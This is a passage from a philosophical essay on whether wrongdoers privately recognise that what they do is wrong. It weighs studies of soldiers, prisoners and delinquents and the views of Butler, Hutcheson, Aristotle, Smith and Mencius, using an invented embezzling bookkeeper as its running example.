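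Studies of soldiers face the same difficulty. Shira Maguen and colleagues (2010) examined 2,797 American soldiers returning from Iraq, 40% of whom said they had killed someone or been responsible for a death. This group had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, drank more and had more trouble with anger and relationships than the rest, even after the researchers allowed for how much combat each soldier had seen. Killing in combat is usually legal, and a soldier's comrades may praise him for it, so fear of punishment or contempt doesn't explain his distress very well, unless he is thinking of what people at home would say.

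But distress at having killed someone isn't necessarily guilt. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel terrible in a way no bystander would, because *he* did it. We would think less of him if he didn't, although nobody thinks he did anything wrong, and he may not think so either. Williams called this feeling "agent-regret". A soldier who shot an armed enemy might feel the same, so we can't tell from his nightmares alone whether he feels agent-regret or guilt.

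Brett Litz and colleagues (2009) use the term "moral injury" for the lasting harm people suffer after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates their deeply held moral beliefs. The concept is useful for treating veterans, since someone who believes he murdered a prisoner needs different help from someone who is afraid of loud noises. But it can't show that everyone has a conscience, because by definition only people who hold the relevant moral beliefs can have a moral injury. Soldiers who shot prisoners and felt fine about it are not counted.

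At most, this research shows that many people who have done serious harm are troubled by it even when they have little to fear from others. Some say they are troubled because they did wrong, and there is no special reason to doubt them.

### Guilt and going back to jail

Locke argued that an innate moral principle which never affected what anyone did would be pointless. *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), a study by June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez, bears on whether guilt affects what people do. They measured how prone 476 jail inmates were to guilt and to shame, and followed up 332 of them a year after release. Inmates who were more prone to guilt were less likely to have reoffended. Proneness to shame did not predict reoffending overall. However, inmates prone to shame tended to blame other people for what they had done, and those who blamed others reoffended more. When the researchers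 controlled for this tendency to blame others, proneness to shame also predicted less reoffending.

This fits the distinction between the two emotions quite well. Someone who thinks "I did a bad thing" can try not to do it again, whereas someone who thinks "people see me as scum" can get some relief by deciding that the victim provoked him or that the judge was biased. Still, the study can't show that guilt itself stopped anyone from reoffending, because people prone to guilt may also differ in other ways that make them less likely to do so.

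It is also only indirect evidence about recognition. Tangney's questionnaires cover how people think they would react in imagined everyday situations, and an inmate may know which answer a decent person would give. They don't cover whether he saw his own crime as wrong while he was committing it. But everyone in the study had ended up in jail, including those most prone to guilt. If their answers were honest, a fairly strong tendency to feel guilty hadn't been enough to keep them out. This fits Butler's view that conscience has more authority than power.

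## Wrongdoers who think they are right: excuses, self-deception and mistaken conscience

People feel guilty only about what they think is wrong, and Hutcheson suspected that many habitual criminals approve of what they do. He wrote that if we mixed freely with robbers, we would find that they consider their gang generous, courageous and even honest. They divide what they steal fairly and are loyal to one another. They look down on their victims as mean and selfish, or as wasteful, and think the money would do more good in the hands of "gallanter Men, who have a Right to a Living". Rakes likewise think they are defending liberty against cunning people who invent rules to rob others of their pleasures.

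Hutcheson added a list of such disguises, which Selby-Bigge reprints. A miser believes he is taking prudent care of his family. A vengeful man says he is defending his honour, soldiers who burn enemy towns say they are defending their country, and a persecutor says he is protecting people's eternal happiness from heretics. A fraudster calls his fraud "artful Conduct", but he doesn't quite belong on the list, because admiring your own cleverness isn't moral approval. The bookkeeper could be proud of how neatly she forges an invoice and still think forgery is wrong. The others make moral claims for what they do, and if they believe those claims, they think they are doing right.

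Hutcheson defended a universal moral sense by pointing to robbers who think of themselves as gallant, share their loot fairly and believe their victims don't deserve their money. If they cared only about loot, he argued, they would have no reason to think of themselves as gallant. Locke had already mentioned robbers who deal fairly with each other, and drew the opposite conclusion. He thought they must be fair because a gang whose members cheat one another breaks up, and that nobody would say people who live by robbery have innate principles of justice. Locke's explanation of the fair shares seems at least as good as Hutcheson's. But the robbers' contempt for their victims fits Hutcheson's view better, since a gang can rob a merchant without first deciding that he doesn't deserve his money.

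But the same example counts against the persistence claim, as do the cruelties that Hutcheson explained as mistaken kindness. A robber who sincerely thinks the merchant deserves to lose his money doesn't privately condemn the robbery. Hutcheson thought such people stay calm because they are "inadvertent to the barbarous and inhuman Consequences of their Actions", so the robber might condemn what he did if someone made him look at the merchant's hungry children. That would show that he *could* recognise the wrong, which is weaker than showing that he does.

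The British moral philosopher Mary Midgley agreed with much of this. In *Wickedness* (1984), she wrote, "Contentedly vicious people do not as a rule describe themselves as vicious". She added that some of them don't bother to justify themselves and dismiss moral questions as pointless. Hutcheson's list leaves these people out, since a thief who finds morality irrelevant doesn't need a flattering fiction to have peace of mind.

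### Excuses we make to ourselves

David, the biblical king, slept with another man's wife and arranged for her husband to die in battle. Almost a year later, the prophet Nathan told him about a rich man with many flocks who took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David was furious and said the rich man deserved to die. Nathan answered, "Thou art the man." In *Sermon X. Upon Self-Deceit*, Butler was struck that David seems to have felt no remorse in all that time, although his own crimes were far worse than the rich man's.

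David plainly knew that it is wrong for the powerful to take what little the weak have, but he hadn't applied this to himself. Butler thought people fail to do so partly because they rarely examine their own conduct and are fond enough of themselves to assume that all is well. They also can't know what they don't attend to, so people who look only at their own side of a case will miss the most obvious things on the other. Thinking harder won't help them, because they are thinking in order to find excuses, which they offer, Butler wrote, "not to others, but to themselves".

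Butler thought that self-deceit is easiest where no exact rule separates right from wrong. People usually know whether they have committed murder, but nobody can say exactly where firm dealing ends and oppression begins, so a landlord can oppress his tenants for decades and think he is only being businesslike. David couldn't have doubted that adultery and murder were wrong, so Butler inferred that he must have deceived himself about the circumstances. Similarly, the bookkeeper can hardly believe that forging invoices is fine in general, but she may believe that her case is special because the owner underpays her.

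According to Butler, people who argue away their guilt still have "at least an implicit suspicion" of where they are at fault. He compared them to people who spend more than they have and never look at their accounts. When they are ruined, they say, truthfully, that they had no idea how much they owed. But they avoided the accounts because they already knew things were bad.

This comparison suggests a way to tell whether someone really believes her excuse. If the bookkeeper sincerely thinks she is only borrowing, she won't mind adding up what she has taken and working out when she can pay it back. If she never adds it up, and turns to something else whenever she gets close, she probably suspects that it isn't a loan. The test isn't perfect, because she might also be avoiding the total for fear of learning how long a prison sentence to expect.

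Butler recommended another test to his congregation. They were to imagine what an enemy who knew them well would accuse them of to damage their reputations, and to examine that part of their lives first. This is good advice, but the test identifies what people expect others to condemn, and they may not condemn it themselves.

Butler is more cautious here than in his second sermon, where conscience passes judgement without being consulted. He said only that there is *perhaps* always a suspicion that something is amiss, which is weaker than a judgement that it is wrong. He also described hard-hearted people who commit plain injustice without, as far as anyone can see, "any real sense at all of it". He considered self-deceit worse than the ordinary vices of passion because it corrupts conscience itself. If conscience can be corrupted, we can't assume that a self-deceiver's conscience still judges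 correctly beneath the self-deception.

### Five excuses

Two American sociologists, Gresham Sykes and David Matza, revived the question of what wrongdoers privately accept. Some of their colleagues, notably Albert Cohen, thought that young delinquents belonged to a subculture that turned respectable values upside down, so that a boy who stole would think stealing was right. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, gave four reasons to doubt this:

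- Many delinquents seem guilty or ashamed when someone catches them. People who truly reject a rule, such as conscientious objectors in wartime, tend to feel indignant or see themselves as martyrs.
- They often admire honest people, including devout mothers and upright priests.
- They distinguish between people they may rob and people they may not. One gang of Jewish boys left Jewish drunkards alone.
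- Their families usually tell them that crime is wrong, even when the families break the law themselves.

These observations make it hard to believe that most delinquents have a complete set of opposite values, but they are weaker evidence that a delinquent thinks robbing strangers is wrong. Sykes and Matza admitted that much of the evidence for guilt came from the impressions of people who worked with young offenders. They took delinquents' choice of victims as a hint that delinquents recognise that what they do is wrong. But a boy who won't steal from friends may, like Shaftesbury's ruffian, see nothing wrong with stealing from strangers.

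If delinquents mostly accept the rules, we need an explanation of how they break them. Sykes and Matza pointed out that nearly every rule has exceptions. The rule against killing doesn't cover enemy soldiers in battle, and criminal law excuses people who acted in self-defence or under compulsion. Delinquents stretch these exceptions further than the rest of society would. Sykes and Matza called the resulting excuses "techniques of neutralization" and described five:

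- **Denial of responsibility.** Bad parents, bad company or a bad neighbourhood made him do it.
- **Denial of injury.** He only "borrowed" the car, or the owner can easily afford the damage.
- **Denial of the victim.** The shopkeeper was a crook and had it coming. Or the victim is so distant that the delinquent barely thinks of him as a person.
- **Condemnation of the condemners.** The police are corrupt, and teachers have favourites, so they have no business judging him.
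- **Appeal to higher loyalties.** He couldn't let his friends down.

The bookkeeper could use any of these. She has debts she never asked for, the firm won't miss the money, the owner pays everyone too little and cheats on his taxes, and she has children to support.

Sykes and Matza thought that a person who uses such excuses still accepts the rule. That seems right, but as with the bookkeeper's talk of borrowing, someone who believes his excuse may not recognise the wrong in his act. The five excuses differ a lot in this respect. A boy who says his friends dragged him into a burglary admits that the burglary was wrong and denies only that he is to blame. A boy who says the shopkeeper deserved it thinks this particular burglary was fair. If he believes that, his excuse has replaced the recognition of wrong that he would still have if the persistence claim were true. The boy who couldn't let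 his friends down may be somewhere in between, since he can think both that he owed them his help and that he wronged the people they robbed.

### Does the excuse come before the act?

Sykes and Matza suggested that excuses also come before a crime and make it possible, though most people think wrongdoers invent them afterwards. If so, neutralisation is a bigger problem for the persistence claim than it first appears. A bookkeeper who thinks of her excuse after stealing must have had at least a moment when she could see the theft for what it was, but one who already believes she is borrowing when she types the first invoice may never have had such a moment.

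Sykes and Matza cited Donald Cressey's *Other People's Money* (1953), which fits her case particularly well because Cressey interviewed imprisoned embezzlers. He concluded that before they took any money, they had found a way of describing the theft, often as borrowing, that let them keep thinking of themselves as trustworthy. But a prisoner who has repeated an excuse for years may not remember when he first thought of it.

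The psychologist Albert Bandura developed a very similar theory, called moral disengagement. On his account, people normally hold back from harming others because they would condemn themselves for it, but they can switch off this response in particular cases, for example by giving what they do a harmless-sounding name, spreading the responsibility over a group, or thinking of the victim as less than human. Ljubicic (2018), in *Who Assuages Feelings of Guilt*, cites Bandura's list as an example of how later writers have given Sykes and Matza too little credit.

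In 1975, Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson tested whether an excuse supplied in advance changes what people do. They asked male students to punish groups of people for bad decisions by choosing the strength of an electric shock, which nobody received. Some students overheard an assistant call the group an animalistic, rotten bunch, while others heard praise or no comment. Those who heard the insult chose stronger shocks. The experimenters supplied the excuse first, so this is fairly good evidence that an excuse can make people crueller, but it doesn't show that people usually invent one for themselves before they act. The students may also have believed that worse people deserved worse punishment, without switching off their consciences.

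Robert Agnew (1994) studied excuses for violence in ordinary life, using a national survey that interviewed the same American teenagers repeatedly. Few of them approved of violence in general, but many accepted excuses for it in particular situations, and those who did were more likely to be violent later. This supports Sykes and Matza's claim that excuses make wrongdoing easier, although something else, such as a violent home, might produce both the excuses and the violence.

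Ljubicic notes that some effective treatment programmes for offenders are based on the assumption that specific justifications lie behind their crimes. If offenders commit fewer crimes after learning to give up their excuses, the excuses probably helped cause the crimes. But these programmes often teach other things too, such as controlling anger, so we can't infer from their success how much the excuses mattered.

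The criminologist Travis Hirschi pointed out in 1969 that an excuse for one offence can prepare the way for the next, so for repeated crimes it may be a mistake to ask whether the excuse or the crime came first. A bookkeeper might recognise her first theft as wrong, excuse it to herself afterwards, and see nothing wrong in the later ones.

### What prisoners think of themselves

In *Behind bars but above the bar* (2013), Constantine Sedikides and colleagues asked prisoners to compare themselves with other people on nine desirable traits, including morality, kindness, honesty, trustworthiness and compassion. The prisoners rated themselves above the average prisoner on all nine. They also rated themselves above the average person outside prison on every trait except obeying the law, where they considered themselves average. If they privately condemned themselves, we might expect them to have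 rated their own characters lower.

Criminals can think well of themselves without approving of their crimes, just as most people believe they are kinder than average and can still remember being cruel to someone.

A follow-up, *Explaining the Better-Than-Average Effect Among Prisoners* (Taylor, Eisenbarth and colleagues, 2020), surveyed 85 men in two British prisons, mostly there for sexual offences, and 67 men from the surrounding area about the crimes themselves. On a scale from 1 to 7, the prisoners rated the moral wrongness of their own crimes at 5.86 on average, and that of the same crimes committed by someone else at 5.99. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. More prisoners admitted guilt than denied it. They condemned most kinds of crime about as strongly as the other men did, and theft more strongly.

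The prisoners also made excuses. Most said they hadn't intended their crime, and they thought it was less typical of their behaviour than other prisoners' crimes were of theirs. At least half believed that more than 50% of the population had committed a sexual crime, while 9% of the men outside prison believed this. Someone who believes this can tell himself that he is no worse than his neighbours, though prisoners may also overestimate crime because they live among convicted criminals. But they didn't blame their circumstances much. They rated hardship as a smaller cause of their own imprisonment (2.90 out of 7) than of the average prisoner's (4.17), which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were denying responsibility.

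This is some of the better evidence that offenders usually recognise that what they did was wrong, and it fits the self-ratings quite well. These men seem to have thought of themselves as decent people who had done something bad. But they answered after being convicted, and prisoners have good reason to learn which answers sound remorseful, even on a private questionnaire. Some of them must also have rated their own crimes at 1 or 2, because the standard deviation was 2.03 with an average so near the top of the scale. Narcissistic prisoners tended to give their crimes lower ratings.

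Ordinary quarrels show a similar difference between how people see their own conduct and how others see it. In *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (1990), Roy Baumeister and colleagues asked people to describe one time someone had angered them and one time they had angered someone else. As victims, people tended to describe the other person's behaviour as arbitrary or incomprehensible, with lasting consequences, but as perpetrators they tended to describe their own as understandable and the incident as isolated and now over. Because the same people gave both kinds of account, the difference can't be explained by perpetrators being a special type of person.

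We can't tell from these stories alone whether the perpetrators thought they had been right. A man can explain why he shouted at his wife and still think he shouldn't have. But the stories do show how a perpetrator could underestimate a wrong without approving of it. The man knows what led up to the shouting, but he may not know that his wife lay awake afterwards.

### Violence that feels like a duty

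The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai think that perpetrators often need no excuse. In *The prevailing wisdom*, a chapter of their book *Virtuous Violence* (2014), they claim that most violence is morally motivated, although the people who commit it usually have other motives too. They mean that the perpetrator uses violence to create or maintain relationships as he believes they ought to be. A father who beats a disobedient son to uphold his authority, or a gang member who avenges a friend, believes he is doing what he should, even if we think he is badly wrong.

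On this view, Sykes and Matza misunderstood many of their delinquents. Bandura asks children in a questionnaire whether it is all right to fight to protect their friends, and counts agreement as moral *disengagement*. Fiske and Rai would say that a boy who agrees is morally engaged, since he thinks loyalty requires him to fight. His answer fits both interpretations, so to decide between them we would need to know whether he also accepts a rule against fighting and needs the excuse to get around it.

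Fiske and Rai also argue that a killer's distress need not be a sign of conscience. In an essay excerpted in *How Could They?*, Rai points out that people often find it hard to do what they believe is right. Most of us think we should jump into icy water to save someone from drowning, but we wouldn't enjoy it. Likewise, a man who trembles before he kills someone in revenge may believe the killing is his duty and only find it hard to do.

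The theory is much more convincing for revenge than for crimes committed for money. According to a review in Times Higher Education, Fiske and Rai extend it to armed robbers, who they think want to raise their moral standing among their peers, get even with rivals or put right some injury. People may rob because they are desperate or bad at planning, so the fact that robbery is a poor way to earn a living doesn't show that their motives are moral. And wanting your friends to admire you isn't the same as thinking you are right. Hutcheson made the same claim about robbers, with hardly more evidence.

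A reader responding to Arnold Kling's *A paragraph to ponder* objected that nothing could refute Fiske and Rai's theory, because we can always suppose that a mugger thinks society owes him the money. This objection is serious, because if Fiske and Rai can attribute a moral motive to anyone who has a grievance, they will find moral motives everywhere. The reader also thought that the mugger knows he is doing wrong, since he wouldn't want anyone to mug him. That argument is weaker, because nobody wants to lose his wallet, whatever he thinks about morality.

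The word "most" also goes beyond the evidence. Fiske and Rai (2014), in *The dénouement*, concede that the available data can't show what proportion of violence, or even of homicide, is morally motivated. Their many examples of perpetrators who thought they were doing right are enough to refute the claim that *every* wrongdoer recognises the wrong, but they don't show how common such cases are.

### Huckleberry Finn and Heinrich Himmler

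A person's conscience can also be mistaken. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, takes an example from Mark Twain's novel. Huck, a white boy from Missouri, is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery on a raft. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck begins to feel guilty. Jim's owner, Miss Watson, has never done Huck any harm, and now Jim is talking about stealing his own children from their owner. Huck resolves to turn Jim in and at once feels "light as a feather". As he sets off for the shore in a canoe, Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. When two men hunting for runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck can't bring himself to betray Jim and says the man is white.

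Bennett points out that all the reasons Huck can think of are reasons to turn Jim in, and only his feelings stop him. Huck believes he has acted wickedly because he is too weak to do his duty. He concludes that trying to do right isn't worth the trouble and gives up on morality, without deciding that slavery is wrong.

So Huck acts against his conscience, as the bookkeeper may, but Huck's conscience is mistaken. His guilt is real. He isn't afraid of punishment, and he feels guiltiest when he has got away with what he did. If we took his guilt as evidence that he had done something wrong, we would conclude that helping a man escape from slavery was wrong. Guilt can show that a person thinks he has broken a moral rule, but we have to judge for ourselves whether the rule is any good.

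A defender of the moral sense might say that Huck's real moral sense is his feeling for Jim, and that what he calls his conscience is only what he learned in Missouri. Twain similarly said that a sound heart and a deformed conscience collide, and conscience loses. Bennett doesn't count sympathy as moral judgement. When a sick, frightened child clings to his mother and screams as the doctor approaches, she feels a strong urge to hold him close and keep the doctor away, but this doesn't mean she thinks she should, and giving in might be wrong. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly replies that Huck responds to Jim as a fellow human being, and that this is a good moral reason for helping him even if Huck doesn't know it.

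Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, doubts that either reading fits the whole novel. Near the end, Jim is locked in a hut, and Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's absurdly elaborate rescue plan, which makes Jim suffer for weeks when they could have freed him quickly. If Huck's sympathy were a reliable moral guide, it should have stopped him. Clarke thinks people need conscious moral reflection to overcome the bad assumptions they grew up with. That seems fair, since Huck's feelings serve him well on the raft but give him no principle to apply later.

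Bennett's other main example is Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the SS and ran the Nazi concentration camps. In a speech to SS generals about the extermination of the Jews, Himmler praised them for having seen hundreds of corpses lying together and "remained decent fellows". He wanted his men to keep their sympathies and kill anyway, and he told his doctor, Felix Kersten, that the killing would be a great burden for him. Bennett thinks this was the language of morality, and that Himmler's monstrous principles overrode his sympathies. Himmler also suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which Kersten put down to a division in Himmler's mind.

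Sympathy for a victim is different from recognising a wrong. The mother feels for her child while the doctor examines the child, but she doesn't think it wrong to allow the examination. So the stomach pains need not mean that Himmler knew he was doing wrong, though someone who believes the persistence claim might take them as a sign that he did. Himmler seems to have treated his revulsion as Rai's rescuer treats the cold water, as something a strong person overcomes. In the same speech, he called the extermination a page of glory that would never be written. It is strange to want a glorious achievement kept secret. Perhaps he had something like Butler's implicit suspicion, or perhaps he only knew what the rest of the world would think.

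Bennett may be too confident about what went on in Himmler's mind. Himmler was speaking to men whose cooperation he needed, and he had an obvious reason to make mass murder sound noble. Historians have also found that Kersten invented parts of his own wartime record. But Bennett's argument requires only that someone could sincerely hold such principles, and it would be surprising if nobody in the SS did.

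Bennett thought people should check their principles against their sympathies. The poet Wilfred Owen did this after he watched men die in the First World War and could no longer believe that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. But Bennett didn't think sympathy should always override principle. A soldier fighting the Nazis might have felt pity that would have made him a pacifist if he had followed it, and Bennett thought he would have been right to fight on. Sympathy can still give people a reason to reconsider a principle, though some people may not have even that reason. Bennett's third example, the eighteenth-century American theologian Jonathan Edwards, wrote that the saints in heaven will rejoice at the sufferings of the damned, and he seems to have felt little conflict about it.

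### Ignorance that people choose

Suppose that a wrongdoer really doesn't know that what he does is wrong. Two philosophers, Gideon Rosen and Michele Moody-Adams, disagree about what we should make of him. Rosen, in papers published in 2003 and 2004, argued roughly as follows:

1. If someone does wrong because he doesn't know that it is wrong, he is to blame only if he is to blame for not knowing.
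2. He is to blame for not knowing only if his ignorance comes from some earlier failure for which he is to blame, such as not stopping to think.
3. He is to blame for that failure only if he knew that it was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing.
4. So if he is to blame at all, at some point he must have done wrong while knowing that it was wrong.

Rosen thinks we can hardly ever be confident that a wrongdoer acted against his own judgement at some point. A person who seems to have done so may have changed his mind just before he acted, because temptation made the act look acceptable. Other people can't easily tell which happened, and he may misremember it himself. One of Rosen's examples is a Hittite lord in the ancient Near East who buys and sells slaves. Everyone the lord respects takes slavery for granted, and it has never occurred to him that the practice needs a defence. Rosen thinks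 it would be unfair to blame him.

Rosen's argument is mainly about blame. It shows that we are seldom entitled to be sure that wrongdoers aren't ignorant, not that most of them are. But the same doubt applies to the persistence claim, because it also depends on what people know when they act.

Moody-Adams argued in *Culture, Responsibility, and Affected Ignorance* (1994) that philosophers excuse such people too easily. "Affected ignorance" means choosing not to know what one can and should know. A manager shows it when he tells his staff to get results and not to bother him with the details. She thought that whole societies can behave like this manager. On her view, people raised in a slaveholding culture are still able to see that slavery is wrong, but they benefit from it and would rather not question it.

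The manager is much like Butler's spendthrift, and experiments provide good evidence that people behave this way. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang gave students a choice between $6 and $5 for themselves. When the students could see that taking $6 would leave another person with $1 instead of $5, about three-quarters took the $5. In another version, the students didn't know which option was better for the other person, but they could find out for free by clicking a button. Forty-four per cent didn't click. Many more students made the selfish choice in this version, apparently because they could do it without knowing that it hurt anyone.

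These students knew that the $6 might come at someone else's expense, and some seem to have avoided finding out because they would have felt obliged to give it up. That would be a limited recognition, of a rule and of the risk that they were about to break it. Others may simply have wanted the $6 and not cared whether someone else lost out.

The experiment supports Moody-Adams most clearly where people already accept the rule and avoid only the facts. The bookkeeper who never adds up what she has "borrowed" is probably in this position. Rosen's Hittite lord is different, because he may know how his slaves live and see nothing wrong with it. If nobody has ever asked him whether slavery is wrong, he can't be avoiding the question. The ancient Greeks had less excuse, since Aristotle reports that some people considered slavery unjust because it rested on force. A Greek slaveholder who had heard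 this argument and refused to think about it might well have had Butler's suspicion. But another might have thought about it, found Aristotle's defence convincing, and kept his slaves with a clear conscience.

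## Whether practice dulls moral perception

A Greek slaveholder with a clear conscience may never have had doubts about slavery. The bookkeeper's case is different if her first false invoice made her feel sick and her fortieth doesn't, since nobody persuaded her in between that it was acceptable. If repetition alone can stop people from seeing that what they do is wrong, the claim that the moral sense survives wrongdoing is true mainly of people who have only recently started doing wrong.

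### Aristotle's two portraits

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle contrasted two people who overindulge in bodily pleasure. The first, who is weak-willed, knows he ought to stop but gives in to his appetite and is sorry afterwards. The second is convinced that he ought to pursue whatever pleasure is at hand. He "stands by his choice" and is unlikely to repent. Aristotle compared weakness of will to epilepsy, which comes in fits, and vice to dropsy or consumption, which persist. He also wrote that "vice is unconscious of itself", meaning that the second man knows what he is doing but doesn't realize it is bad.

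Aristotle thought that arguing with a vicious person won't help. In his view, people reason about what to do from some idea of what is worth pursuing, as mathematicians reason from hypotheses, and vice destroys this starting point through habit. He wrote in Book III of the Nicomachean Ethics that people become unjust by acting unjustly, and that only someone utterly senseless could fail to know this. He added that once someone has become unjust, they can't change this just by wishing, as they can't call back a stone they have thrown.

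If Aristotle is right, his account is a more serious problem for the persistence claim than the customs Locke collected. Parents who left their infants outdoors to die had grown up among people who did the same, but Aristotle's account could also apply to someone with a decent upbringing who knew that stealing was wrong and stole anyway, until it seemed fine to her.

Two books later, Aristotle described bad people quite differently, as full of regret. He thought they can't be friends to themselves because they have an appetite for one thing and wish for another. They look for company because when they are alone they remember many disturbing things they have done and expect to do more. He wrote that some who have committed terrible crimes come to hate life and kill themselves.

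Terence Irwin and Thomas Brickhouse think these are two stages in the same life. A man might begin by pursuing pleasure methodically, perhaps working hard for years to pay for it, and regret nothing. But appetites grow when people indulge them, and eventually they wreck his plans. He then regrets that he can no longer pursue pleasure as sensibly as he used to. This regret would not support the idea that a moral sense survives wrongdoing, since he isn't sorry for anything he has done to anyone else.

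Roochnik (2007), in *Aristotle's Account of the Vicious*, objects that people who can't bear their own memories seem to regret terrible wrongs, not a lack of discipline. He thinks Aristotle's two portraits of the vicious, one calm and one tormented, contradict each other, but that we should forgive him for it because decent people find it hard to believe in a man who does dreadful things calmly. We want him to suffer as his victims did, so we find it easier to picture him tormented. Roochnik compares this to Homer's underworld, where the dead have no bodies but Tantalus is still thirsty, because we want villains to get what they deserve.

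This is a useful warning about the persistence claim in general. The claim may still be true, but it is comforting to believe about wrongdoers, and people would probably accept it on little evidence.

Solis, in *Curable and Incurable Vice in Aristotle* (2025), rejects both readings. He points out that the two stages could just as easily come in the opposite order, with a young man's wild appetites making him miserable until he learns to be a calm and calculating hedonist. Solis thinks Aristotle was describing two kinds of people. Those in Book VII don't regret what they have done and are incurable, while those in Book IX do regret it and are curable. His best evidence is a passage just before the second portrait, where Aristotle asks whether we should drop a friend who has turned bad. Aristotle answers that we should if the friend is incurable, but that if he can still reform, we should help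 him save his character even more readily than his property.

Solis illustrates the difference with two invented men, Igor and Connor, who both grew up indulging themselves and think a good life consists mostly of pleasure. Igor has never come across any other way of living. Connor once took a holiday in a place where people despised overindulgence. He had to restrain himself to fit in, and gradually came to see the point of restraint. At home he went back to his old ways, but the wish to live differently is still there. It is too weak to change what he does, though it leaves him disgusted with himself in a way he can't explain.

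This seems the best of the three readings, mainly because of the passage about friends, though Aristotle never says outright that the regretful people are the curable ones. But neither of Solis's characters has lost his moral perception through practice. Igor never had any, and Connor learned his from his hosts and has kept some of it, so Connor's unease doesn't support an innate moral sense either. The evidence that Aristotle believed moral perception can be lost is his remark that vice destroys the starting point.

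Both portraits also concern bodily pleasure more than harm to others. Aristotle says the divided people fail to do what they think is good *for themselves*. A drinker who regrets his drinking because of his liver hasn't recognised any wrong. The only people who clearly resemble the wrongdoers in the persistence claim are those who have committed terrible crimes and can't stand to remember them.

### What the moral sense writers conceded

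Shaftesbury agreed with Aristotle that habit can destroy a person's sense of right and wrong, but he thought this would take a great deal of practice. He compared the sense to a natural oddity of expression or gesture, such as a facial tic. Disapproving of a tic isn't enough to get rid of it. That takes method, close attention and constant self-correction, and even then, Shaftesbury thought, the tic will return at the first opportunity. A person who has suppressed a tic still has it, so the comparison suggests that habit usually suppresses the moral sense and only rarely removes it.

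He also described how the change might happen. If the man who worships a cruel god out of fear gradually becomes reconciled to the god's cruelty and favouritism, he will become reconciled to those qualities in general, until he regards savage acts as just and even divine. His view of cruelty changes because he gets used to admiring someone cruel, without anyone giving him a reason to change it.

Hutcheson thought that belonging to a party or sect had a similar effect. Members learn to hate outsiders over harmless opinions, and to love fellow members for their "Fury, Rage, and Malice" against the other side. After enough of this, he wrote, it is no wonder to find "our natural Notions of Good and Evil almost lost". Even "almost lost" is a large concession from someone who thought the moral sense was built into every human mind, because party spirit is very common. He thought the people most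 likely to have a natural and good disposition were those who had never joined a sect, or never heard of one.

Custom can also leave people with some sense that an act is wrong but very little idea of how wrong it is. Smith observed in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that people brought up amid violence and falsehood still have some sense that such conduct is improper, but lose "all sense of its dreadful enormity". They regard it as the way of the world, and as necessary to avoid being a dupe. A bookkeeper who trained in a crooked office might see false invoices as wrong but trivial, roughly as most drivers see going slightly over the speed limit. It would be misleading to treat her case as clearly supporting or clearly undermining the persistence claim.

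Smith thought that custom did much more damage to people's judgement of particular practices. His main example was the Greek practice of leaving infants to die, which had also troubled Hutcheson. Smith guessed that it began in extreme poverty, when a parent often couldn't feed both himself and a child. The Greeks continued it when they were richer, and familiarity had "hindered them afterwards from perceiving its enormity". Even Plato and Aristotle accepted it. This is a better answer to Locke than Hutcheson's, because Smith admitted that the Greeks saw nothing wrong and explained why.

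But Smith denied that custom could pervert people's moral feelings entirely. He argued that no society could last a moment if its members usually treated one another as the Greeks treated unwanted infants. That is probably true, but it applies only to whole societies. A society can survive if one embezzler loses all sense that stealing is wrong while everyone around her keeps theirs.

Sagar (2025), in *Adam Smith, David Hume, and the Problem of Moral Relativism*, regrets that scholars have paid so little attention to this part of Smith's book. This part is awkward for the rest of Smith's theory, because a Greek father who tried to judge himself from an impartial spectator's point of view would presumably have imagined a spectator who had no objection.

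The fourth-century BC Chinese philosopher Mencius seems more hopeful at first. He told a story about Ox Mountain, which once had beautiful trees until people from a large city nearby cut them down. With rain and dew, new shoots came up, but cattle and sheep grazed on them, and now the mountain is bare. People who see it assume that it never had any trees. Mencius thought that we make the same mistake about people who seem to have no good in them. He believed that something grows back in them every night, and that in the calm of the early morning their likes and dislikes are a little closer to everyone else's. Then what they do during the day destroys it again.

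Mencius's story of Ox Mountain is a good reason not to infer from someone's present indifference that he never cared, since his capacity to care may remain. But a brief twinge at dawn is much less than the continuous moral knowledge that Wang Yangming, who admired Mencius, attributed to his thief. Mencius added that if the damage continues day after day, the overnight recovery is no longer enough to preserve anything, and the person becomes hardly different from an animal. He doesn't explain how to distinguish someone who would recover if the damage stopped for long enough from someone who no longer can.

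### Four things that practice might dull

These writers say that the moral sense fades, is lost, or is buried, but they don't always make clear what has changed. At least four changes are possible, and each would look different if we could examine the bookkeeper closely.

| What practice dulls | The bookkeeper after forty invoices | How we could find out | Does she still recognise the wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
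| Feeling | She thinks it is theft but no longer feels sick about it. | Measure her bodily arousal as she types, and ask her what she feels. | Yes, unless recognition has to be a feeling. |
| Attention | She types the invoice as routinely as the payroll, and the question doesn't cross her mind. | Ask her without warning, and give her no new facts or arguments. | Not actively as she types, but she still knows it, as she knows her own phone number. |
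| Judgement of her own act | She condemns embezzlers but thinks that what she does is different. | Describe her case as if it were someone else's, and compare her two verdicts. | No. |
| Judgement of the kind of act | She no longer sees anything wrong with stealing from an employer. | Ask her about thefts that don't benefit her, and compare her answers with what she said years ago. | No. |

Feeling can fade while judgement stays the same or improves. Butler wrote in *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) that people who often see others in distress feel less pity each time, but become readier to help if they regularly do so. An experienced nurse may feel very little when she changes a dressing that would make a visitor faint, but we don't think she cares less about her patients than the visitor does. So if we know only that the bookkeeper has stopped feeling sick, we know little about whether she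 still thinks she is stealing.

Loss of attention refutes the strongest version of the persistence claim, which says that the wrongdoer notices the wrong every time. It doesn't refute the weaker version, because an embezzler who would say at once "yes, it's theft" hasn't forgotten that it is. But either kind of lost judgement would refute even the weaker version in her case, provided her answers are sincere. If she has changed her mind only about her own case, her general belief that embezzlement is wrong could still help someone correct her, but if she has changed her mind about embezzlement itself, it's unclear what would.

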